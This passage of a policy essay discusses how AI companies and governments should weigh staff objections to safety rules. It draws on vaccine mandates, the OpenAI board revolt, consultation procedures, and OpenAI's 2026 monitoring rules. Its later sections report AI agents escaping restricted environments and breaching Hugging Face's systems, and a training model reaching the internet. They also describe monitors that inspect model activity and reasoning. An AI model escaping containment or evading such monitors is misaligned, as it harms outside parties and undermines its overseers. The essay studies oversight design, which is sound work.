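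The shortage figures could hide losses. Homes reported each week only whether they were short of staff, so a home that was already short gave the same answer after losing three more people. Homes also had a reason to under-report, because admitting a shortage could bring a citation from inspectors. McGarry himself called the measure "somewhat of a crude" one in Skilled Nursing News' *Nursing Home Vaccine Mandate-Induced Staff Exodus Largely Unfounded* (2022). The data also end on 14 November 2021, less than four weeks after the mandates in Oregon and Washington took effect. But *Measures to Prevent and Control COVID-19 in Skilled Nursing Facilities*, a later review of the research, supports the result, reporting that state and federal mandates raised vaccination by several percentage points without a notable effect on staffing.

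### The staff that English care homes lost

England's Covid-19 vaccine mandate did drive care home staff away. From 11 November 2021, everyone working in a care home for the elderly had to have two vaccine doses unless they were medically exempt. Most respondents to the government's consultation had opposed the requirement, as had a trade union. Girma and Paton, in *Covid-19 vaccines as a condition of employment*, estimated the mandate's effect by comparing English care homes with two groups it didn't cover, Welsh care homes and other social care in England. They used these groups to estimate what would have happened in each English area without the mandate.

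The share of care-home staff who were unvaccinated fell from about 16 to 4 per cent. Girma and Paton attribute most of the fall to the mandate, which they estimate left 28,000 to 41,000 fewer unvaccinated staff. But the mandate also reduced the workforce by 3 to 4 per cent, or 14,000 to 18,000 people, so some of the rise in the vaccination rate came from unvaccinated people leaving. The share of agency workers rose from 3.7 to about 5 per cent. In June 2022, three months after the government revoked the mandate, the workforce was still about 2 per cent smaller than before the mandate was announced.

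Before the mandate, the government expected that homes would have to replace about 37,000 workers, with a range from 15,000 to 60,000. The later estimate measures the net loss after homes had hired whomever they could, so it doesn't show that this forecast was too high. The government had also assumed that homes would replace nearly everyone who left. This was too optimistic, so people who had warned of shortages were partly right.

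The English loss is compatible with the American results. England had about 460,000 care-home staff in roughly 11,000 homes, so a fall of 3.5 per cent meant losing an average of one or two people per home. A loss that small might not be reported as a shortage, and the American survey could easily have missed it.

Girma and Paton found no evidence that the mandate reduced Covid deaths among residents, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out. Vaccination prevented infection less well than people had hoped, and thinner staffing may have harmed residents in other ways. The feasibility claim predicts this pattern of a definite loss of staff and no visible gain in safety. But the objectors would have been wrong to treat the departures as proof that the mandate was useless. If the vaccine had stopped infections well, losing 3.5 per cent of staff might have been worth it.

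Staffing also fell most where unemployment was low and people could more easily find other work. In a city like Birmingham, with nearly twice the national unemployment rate, the fall was about 1.4 percentage points smaller than average. AI researchers are more like the care workers who had plenty of other offers, so Houston's 0.6 per cent gives a developer little reason to expect small losses.

### The revolt at OpenAI

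On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate Altman and then resign. They threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs, if the board refused. One of the directors who had dismissed Altman also signed. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

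The staff objected to the removal of their chief executive, not to a safety requirement, so the revolt is no evidence about whether engineers would resign over one. Many also had money at stake, since the company had been arranging for employees to sell shares. But the revolt shows that a board with full legal authority can lose to its staff in five days.

The threat was unusually strong because nearly everyone signed and a single rich employer was ready to hire them all at once. The board would have had almost nobody left to run the company, and the job offer removed the usual risk of quitting first and finding that nobody followed. A dispute over a safety review would probably divide staff, as SB 1047 did, and a rival might hire only the best-known researchers.

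### Why AI researchers have bargaining power

Many care-home jobs require no formal qualifications, yet English homes struggled to replace the staff they lost. An AI developer that loses a dozen of its best researchers will find it much harder to replace them, because few people can do the work, rivals will pay heavily for those who can, and much of what a team knows about its own model isn't written down.

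In November 2026, organisers proposed using the scarcity of replacement staff to make AI companies safer. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff was already helping employees who wanted to organise. American labour law protects employees who act together over working conditions, even if there are only two of them and they have no recognised union. A company can't lawfully dismiss them for belonging to such a group or for striking over those conditions. They lose this protection if they strike over a safety issue unrelated to their working conditions, but the organisers thought that would matter little because a company would hesitate to dismiss people it couldn't replace.

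The organisers suggested that organised staff could hold companies to promises such as admitting independent evaluators. Staff at rival companies could also make agreements with each other. Suppose OpenAI's leaders wanted to build a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic would build it if they didn't. OpenAI's researchers could ask Anthropic's to refuse as well, which would remove the excuse. The organisers acknowledged that some of these agreements might be legally doubtful, and that other developers could still go ahead.

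One example suggests that staff pressure may help tighten a company's limits. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified systems, and employees complained in public and in private that the company had rushed the deal, as Gold reported in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*. Three days after announcing the agreement, OpenAI tightened its wording on surveillance. Outsiders had criticised the contract just as sharply, so nobody can tell how much the staff contributed. The added wording that Altman posted didn't mention autonomous weapons.

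The same methods would work for staff who wanted looser rules. A dozen researchers could refuse to work until Anthropic dropped its 14-day wait before using a new model for research on the next one. They would have leverage because they are hard to replace, whether or not the wait made anyone safer. A contractor who reads abusive material all day may have a far better complaint but no leverage. Weighing objections by the threats behind them would therefore favour the best-paid staff, whatever they wanted.

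Researchers may not keep this advantage for long. The organisers urged staff to act soon because AI systems that do AI research could begin to make human researchers replaceable as early as 2027. If that happens, a prediction that a rule will fail because researchers would leave could be out of date within a year or two.

### One company's rule and a law for every developer

Jennifer Bridges, a nurse who sued Houston Methodist, told The Texas Tribune that by the time she lost her job, a private nurse-staffing company had already recruited her and was comfortable with her position. The hospital's rule ended her job there, but she could keep working as a nurse.

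An engineer who dislikes her company's safety rules can leave for another developer, and the danger can move with her. If a careful developer loses staff to a careless one, the public may end up less safe, even though every remaining employee follows the rules. Good design can't entirely remove this weakness in leadership mandates.

A law that binds every developer in the country mostly prevents staff from escaping a requirement by changing employers. Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff an escape from a decision of OpenAI's board, but not from a federal statute that applied to Microsoft too. Anyone determined to avoid such a law would have to give up building advanced AI or go abroad. England's mandate shows that a general law can still drive people out. It covered every care home for the elderly, but staff could move to kinds of care work it didn't cover or leave the field. AI researchers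 can leave their field too, although few jobs outside it would probably pay as well.

Moving abroad is harder than changing employers. A researcher may need a visa, her family may not want to go, and she needs a developer there with enough computing power for her work. A company that relocates may still be subject to the law. To escape SB 1047, a company would have had to give up its Californian customers as well as move its offices out of the state.

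Relocation can work better against rules on what happens inside a company than against rules on what it sells. A country can refuse to let a foreign developer sell an untested model, but it will struggle to inspect that developer's laboratory or stop it from using a dangerous model for its own research. An accident there could still harm people in the country that passed the law. If enough capable researchers moved, the country would lose control over their work and still face the danger. That possibility is a good reason for governments to seek agreements with the countries where developers might go. It is a weaker reason for repeal, because a country that drops its rules whenever developers threaten to move will end up with the rules of the most permissive country.

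### What yielding teaches

Giving in to a threatened walkout may be cheaper in the short term but more expensive later if it encourages further threats. Suppose a rule prevents $10 million of harm a year, and losing the staff who oppose it would cost $15 million. Over one year, keeping the rule would cost the company $5 million more than dropping it. But if giving in encourages staff to threaten to leave over two other rules of the same value, and the manager gives in again, the company loses $30 million of protection each year. Other employees will also have noticed that management gave in to a threat after rejecting a well-argued memo.

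Refusing every demand that comes with a threat would be a mistake too, because the people making it may be right. The manager should ask whether the complaint would have justified a change if it had come from a junior employee with no other job offers. If so, she should make the change for every team and publish the reason. If not, she can still lighten the burden without weakening the protection, such as by shortening the queue for a review. She will find it easier to refuse if the company has trained a second person for each critical job before any dispute starts.

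Governments have another reason to be firm. If they back down on a law as soon as one developer's staff threaten to leave, the developers that have already complied learn that they spent money on compliance for nothing.

### When to believe the prediction

Polls and petitions are weak evidence that people will leave, since answering or signing one doesn't commit anyone to going. Much stronger evidence includes job offers they have accepted, shares they have given up, what the same group did after the last unwelcome rule, and a count of leavers by team. The breakdown by team matters because a company that loses 2 per cent of its staff may barely notice, unless all of them worked on detecting break-ins.

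The best way to find out whether staff will evade a requirement is to try it on a few teams first and compare a sample of their safety forms with what they actually did. If a third of the sampled forms are false after a month, the prediction of evasion was right, and the manager needs to find out why. Staff may lack the time, in which case the company can remove other work, or they may have learned that nobody reads the forms.

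Suppose six engineers who run a developer's security monitoring say they will resign over a rule requiring a second person to approve every change. They have offers from a rival, new hires would take nine months to train, and in a two-week trial the approvals delayed urgent repairs by an average of five hours. These facts make the engineers' objection a credible warning that the rule would make the company less safe. Their manager could exempt urgent repairs from prior approval and have a second person check them the next morning. If the six still threatened to leave, she would have to weigh nine months of weaker monitoring against what the approvals prevent. She should start training replacements in either case.

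## How to consult staff without giving them a veto

In a consultation, the person in charge asks for objections, answers them, and then decides. For example, if engineers complain that an approval rule delays urgent repairs by five hours, their manager can exempt those repairs without letting the engineers make the decision. Consultation takes time, and staff may resent it if they suspect the decision was made before anyone asked them.

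### From the pyjama factory to a joint experiment

In 1948, Lester Coch and John French published an experiment at the Harwood pyjama factory in Virginia, where workers resisted frequent changes to their jobs. Managers explained a change and the new piece rates to one group, which had no say in them. Another group chose representatives to help work out the new job, and in two more groups every worker took part. Output in the group with no say fell and barely recovered, and some workers quit. The groups in which everyone took part recovered fastest and eventually produced more than before. When the remaining members of the no-say group later took part in planning another change, their output recovered quickly too.

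C. S. Bartlem and Edwin Locke re-examined the experiment in 1981 and argued that the groups differed in more than participation. The groups were small and did different jobs, and the workers who took part had seen a more vivid demonstration of why the company needed to cut costs. They may also have had better reason to think the new piece rates fair. Locke (1982) cited this critique in support of his point that workers are most likely to resist having their jobs timed when they distrust management. He added that managers often earn this distrust, for example by cutting piece rates once people work faster. An engineer whose company has twice made a "temporary" rule permanent has a similar reason to resist the next one.

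The psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez later disagreed about the same question. Latham thought that helping to set a goal made little difference to people's commitment or performance, while Erez thought it mattered, and both had results to support their view. According to *It was science at its best*, a retrospective from SIOP, an American society of psychologists, they reviewed each other's studies and designed experiments together, with Locke as mediator.

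The joint experiments, published in 1988, showed that much of the disagreement came from how the experimenters had assigned goals. In Erez's studies they had only told people the goal, while in Latham's they had also explained the reason for it. When people heard a reason, an assigned goal worked about as well as one they had helped to set. Much of the apparent benefit of participation therefore came from the explanation that came with it.

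Those participants worked on short, simple tasks, and the experimenters didn't need to learn anything from them. A company often needs to learn from its staff. Explaining the reasons for a safety review may get a manager much of the acceptance she wants from engineers, but she has to ask them to find out whether the review works. They may know, for example, that the form requires a file that no longer exists.

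Fair procedure may also affect whether staff follow a rule when nobody is checking. Tom Tyler and Steven Blader reported two surveys in 2005, one of corporate bankers and one of employees across many companies. Employees' belief that their company's rules were legitimate and matched their own values predicted rule-following better than the rewards and punishments they expected. Employees who thought their company's procedures were fair were more likely to hold those beliefs. The surveys can't show that fair procedures made employees follow the rules, since people who like their employer may both follow its rules and think well of its procedures. If the effect is real, hearing staff out politely could also get them to follow a useless rule.

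### Who decides, who replies, and what applies meanwhile

Governments and agencies have long had procedures that oblige decision-makers to hear objections without obeying them.

| Procedure | Who decides | Who must reply | Does the rule apply meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US notice and comment | The agency, subject to the courts | The agency, to every significant point | Normally not until the final rule takes effect |
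| EU Directive 89/391 | The employer | The employer must discuss the issue, but need not answer each point in writing | Yes, the employer's safety duties continue |
| German co-determination | Employer and works council together, or a conciliation committee | Each side must negotiate | A law applies; a company's own rule normally waits |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, differing professional opinion | A senior manager, after a panel reports | That manager, in writing | Yes, the agency's existing position stands |
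| NASA formal dissent | The next level of management | That level of management | The decision waits if possible, but the project may go ahead |

Under notice and comment, an American agency publishes a proposed rule and invites anyone to send written comments. It then considers them, revises the rule if it sees fit, and publishes the final version with an explanation. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. Objectors can sue, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency ignored an important problem.

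The agency answers each distinct argument once, however many people make it. Ten thousand copies of one letter need one answer, and so does a single engineer's evidence that no existing computer can run a required test. Counting objections would also be easy to abuse. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received millions of comments on internet regulation under false names.

An agency with good cause, such as an emergency, can put a rule into force before asking for comments. An AI developer would probably find this approach most suitable in the weeks after an accident. Notice and comment also lets outsiders take part, which most consultation inside companies does not. A developer that asks only its own engineers about a security rule will hear about the delays, but it won't hear from the hospital whose records a model might steal.

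The European Union's Directive 89/391, adopted in 1989, requires employers to consult workers or their representatives about health and safety at work. Representatives can propose measures, and they can appeal to the national authority if they think the employer's protections are inadequate. The directive concerns dangers to workers, so a contractor who reads abusive material all day could rely on it, but it mostly wouldn't cover a rule to stop models from attacking strangers.

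German law gives staff more power. Where a statute lets the employer choose how to protect health and safety, the employer needs the agreement of the works council, a body that employees elect. The employer also needs the council's agreement for technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour. If the two sides can't agree, either can go to a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, and its decision binds both. The works council can therefore stop an employer from acting alone, but the committee can overrule the council, and the council can't bargain away a duty that the law imposes.

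According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI's monitoring covered all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, by October 2026. Records of what a coding agent does will usually include what engineers asked it to do. In Germany, a system like that would probably need the works council's agreement, and the council could reasonably ask that managers not use the records to judge anyone's productivity.

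The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power, has separate procedures for disagreeing with draft decisions and with established positions, and an employee can use either without gathering signatures. An employee who disagrees with a draft can refuse to concur and explain why in writing, and the manager responsible must respond before signing. An employee who disagrees with an established position can file a differing professional opinion. A panel that includes one member chosen from names the employee suggests reviews the opinion, and a senior manager decides after reading the panel's report. The employee can appeal that decision to the agency's top staff official.

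At NASA, an engineer who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or ask for a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides set out the facts and their positions and take them to the next level of management. A project manager who decides to go ahead in the meantime has to tell the managers at that level.

OpenAI could have used a procedure like NASA's when two employees warned executives about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in. The executives who were trying to meet the launch date would not have made the final decision unless nobody ranked above them, in which case the board would have had to decide. The procedure would also have left a record of the warning that outsiders could request. OpenAI's letter of 31 August to Representative Greg Casar did not mention the warning, according to lawmakers quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew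 of cybersecurity incidents’*.

Written records of staff objections can embarrass a company in court, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer that staff object in conversation. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own safety policies. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman said the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major developer has found. A file of written warnings, each with a weak reply, would help the state prove its case. Companies may therefore keep good records of objections only if a law requires it.

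### The dismissals at OpenAI

By 1 October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the main technical contact for METR, the outside group that examined the incident with OpenAI's permission.

The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. On 1 September, a news site claimed that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had set their messages to Ryan Greenblatt to disappear. Greenblatt, then chief scientist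 at Redwood Research, had helped METR read the records of the break-in. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three researchers.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the three had described and that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics.

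The three AI safety researchers OpenAI fired deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only orally, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the company fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a proposal on that subject with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from it first. Greenblatt denies leaking anything.

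Wang's case is different. She says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it. She says she then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. The spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

Outsiders can't judge between these accounts, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its model designs, and someone can be right about safety and still break a confidentiality rule. The three have an interest in saying they were dismissed for their warnings. But whichever account is true, the dismissals can discourage other staff from speaking up, because employees who don't know why the three were dismissed can't tell how to avoid the same outcome.

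Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups, but OpenAI says its staff hold critical debates about safety every day. If Korbak is right, executives can no longer treat staff silence as a sign that a rule is working, which the Bayesian test in the discussion of expertise would otherwise allow.

Consultation in an AI company needs clear limits on what staff may say and to whom. Korbak has asked for such limits in dealings with auditors. When Anthropic granted METR "employee-like access" in October 2026, it told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. An engineer can follow that rule without guessing. A company should also tell staff which apps they may use and name someone who can answer questions about unclear cases the same day.

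When a company dismisses an employee who recently raised an objection, it should give her the reason in writing and let her appeal to someone outside her chain of command. An appeal wouldn't protect an employee who leaked secrets, since the evidence would count against her. Casar and 19 other House Democrats sought a similar explanation from OpenAI on 29 October. They asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

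### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious AI incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on their reports. If an employee proves that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected illegality.

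METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI, so SB 53 doesn't obviously protect what an employee tells it. Lawmakers had a reason to restrict who can receive protected reports. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both resigned from OpenAI, praised SB 1047 for protecting only disclosures to government officials, because this kept companies' legitimate secrets safe. They warned in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) that without whistleblower protections, the public would have to rely on what companies chose to disclose.

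Private evaluators are beginning to do work that government inspectors do in other industries. If a law requires developers to admit them, as Amodei has proposed, it should also protect staff who answer the evaluators' questions truthfully. It could require the evaluators to keep trade secrets, and punish those who don't.

An engineer who complains alone that a rule is too strict still depends mostly on her company's goodwill to avoid punishment. A developer that wants to hear both these complaints and warnings should promise in its own policy not to punish either.

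### OpenAI's monitoring rules of August 2026

OpenAI announced stronger safeguards, including new monitoring rules, on 18 August 2026, five weeks after the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of one). Anything suspicious goes to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can see. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

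In June, on-call staff looked at an alert and advised that the test could continue. Under the new 30-minute limit, staff doubt leads to a pause.

The rule covered reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and evaluations that involved tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, OpenAI extended it to all use with tools. The company put the overhead at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute it monitors (the computing power used to run the models). A spokesperson called this a cost of internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

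An engineer who dislikes the rule will probably complain about the pauses, because she notices them, but they may be the smaller burden. To take invented numbers, suppose 400 workloads run all day, the system flags 2 per cent of them daily, and staff pause each flagged workload for half an hour. Eight workloads then lose half an hour each, which is 4 of 9,600 workload-hours, or about 0.04 per cent.

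If these workloads spend all their computing on inference, a 20 per cent overhead takes up 1,920 workload-hours a day, 480 times as much as the pauses. Each pause would have to last ten days to take up as much. If inference accounts for only half of the computing, the overhead is still 240 times as large as the loss from the pauses. Differences in workload size don't reverse the result. If one giant training run used as much computing as the other 399 workloads combined, pausing it for half an hour would reduce the day's computing by about 1 per cent.

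The alerts also take up staff time. If each one occupies one person from each of the three teams for half an hour, eight alerts a day take 12 hours of staff time. If alerts arrive evenly around the clock, two or three will wake people every night. Staff who complain about pauses may really be objecting to lost sleep, which the company could deal with by paying for a night shift.

OpenAI has published some evidence that the monitoring works. When it replayed the July incident with its upgraded monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. The evidence is weak because the people who upgraded the monitors knew what had happened in July, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the result.

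An incident in September is better evidence because OpenAI's staff didn't know it was coming. A model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Monitoring didn't prevent the escape, but staff learned of it far sooner than they had in July.

### Four objections to the monitoring rules

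Suppose OpenAI's engineers made four objections to these rules. They are hypothetical, but each is the kind that a manager should expect.

The engineers might well be right that nearly all the alerts are false, and that could be a reason to change the rule. OpenAI deliberately set its cheapest detectors to catch as much as possible, with later stages meant to filter out the false alarms. On the invented figures, a month brings 240 alerts. If 239 are false and one stops a break-in, the company has lost 120 workload-hours to pauses, which is a small loss for preventing one.

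False alarms still do harm, because people who get many of them learn to dismiss them. If 200 of the 240 came from one harmless software update, the company should teach the system to recognise that update, then replay recorded escapes to check that the system still catches them. Staff would then have 40 alerts a month to investigate, and the duty to pause would stay. An engineer who showed that the monitors missed most planted escapes would have a much stronger objection, because the company would be accepting the 20 per cent for very little benefit.

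If staff object that nobody consulted them, the company should explain why and consult them now. OpenAI's announcement gave reasons for the rules but did not mention consulting the staff who would work under them. If OpenAI didn't consult them, the emergency was a good excuse in August but becomes a weaker one each month. The company should explain, for example, why staff have 30 minutes to clear an alert and not 60, and then ask on-call engineers whether 30 is enough. If they say the records they need take 40 minutes to load, the company should make the records load faster or adjust the limit. The reason for the change would be this fault, which the company would have to fix even if it had consulted everyone beforehand.

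"Small models don't need this" is an objection to the scope of the rule. OpenAI's August rule already left out models less capable than Sol, and the engineers might argue that the threshold should be higher. If they are right, raising it would save the company far more than acting on the complaints about false alarms. Suppose 100 of the 400 workloads use models that can't break out of anything, and every workload uses the same amount of computing. Exempting those 100 would save a quarter of the overhead, or 480 workload-hours a day on the larger estimate, which is 120 times the hours lost to all the pauses.

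The company can test the claim by giving such models as much help as possible to escape in a sealed environment, and by continuing to monitor a random sample of their work after exempting the rest. It should decide what to exempt based on both what a model can do and what it can access, because a weak model with a stolen administrator's password may be more dangerous than a highly capable one with no tools. The same evidence could lead the company to widen the rule. By late October, OpenAI had revised its own rule to cover most workloads for models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

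If staff threaten to leave unless the manager drops the pauses, she should not change the rule. The threat is information about staffing, and if she believes it, she should start training replacements. She should also ask why they want to leave. If they haven't slept through a night since August, she should fix the rota, as she should have done if they had raised the problem without a threat. If on-call staff have used up what researchers call their compliance budget, she can relieve them of some less useful duty.

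### While the objection is pending

When staff call a rule too strict, it should normally stay in force while the company considers their objection. Suspending it would expose people outside the company to the danger and give staff a veto, since they could keep raising new objections. The company can compensate staff for most burdens afterwards, for instance with time off or extra computing power, but it should take more care with burdens it can't reverse. If researchers object to losing a dangerous prototype, the company can encrypt it and lock it away, as OpenAI did after the break-in, and decide whether to delete it after hearing their case.

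When staff say that a rule is too lax, the same concern for outsiders favours stopping the activity, if the warning is specific and a pause would cause little disruption. NASA lets its project managers go ahead despite a dissent, but an AI developer should be more reluctant to allow this, because the manager would be accepting a risk on behalf of strangers who don't know about it. In both cases the company needs a deadline for its reply, perhaps 14 days. If the manager misses it, the objection should go to the next level up, so that she can't win by ignoring it.

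If a rule isn't urgent, the company can try it on some teams before imposing it on all. It should choose the teams at random, since volunteers would probably be the ones who like the rule. It should also write down beforehand which results would change its mind. Just after a break-in, a company can't responsibly leave half its teams unmonitored for a comparison, but it can monitor everyone and vary only the details. For example, it can give half the teams a simpler alert screen and see which half clears false alarms faster.

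A pilot can also be too short to settle the question. If none of the 240 alerts in a month were real, the company could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one alert in 80 is real, but it could not rule out a rate of one in 1,000. Even at that rate, pausing for half an hour might be worthwhile.

Every new rule should have a review date, so that staff who lost the argument know when they can bring new evidence. If OpenAI's managers had set a review for 90 days after the August announcement, they would have needed to record from the start how many alerts were false, how many planted escapes the monitors missed, how long the pauses lasted and how often staff were on call at night. They could then have applied the necessity part of the proportionality test by asking whether a less burdensome system would catch as much.

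The company also has to decide what happens if nobody carries out the review. If the rule lapses, managers who dislike it can end it by not holding the review. If the rule continues, it may become a formality. It would be better to keep the rule in force and require a named executive to explain the missed review to the board. If the review finds that detectors that use less computing power catch the same planted escapes with an overhead of 8 per cent, the engineers who complained about the computing power should get back what is saved, and staff should keep pausing any workload they can't clear in 30 minutes.
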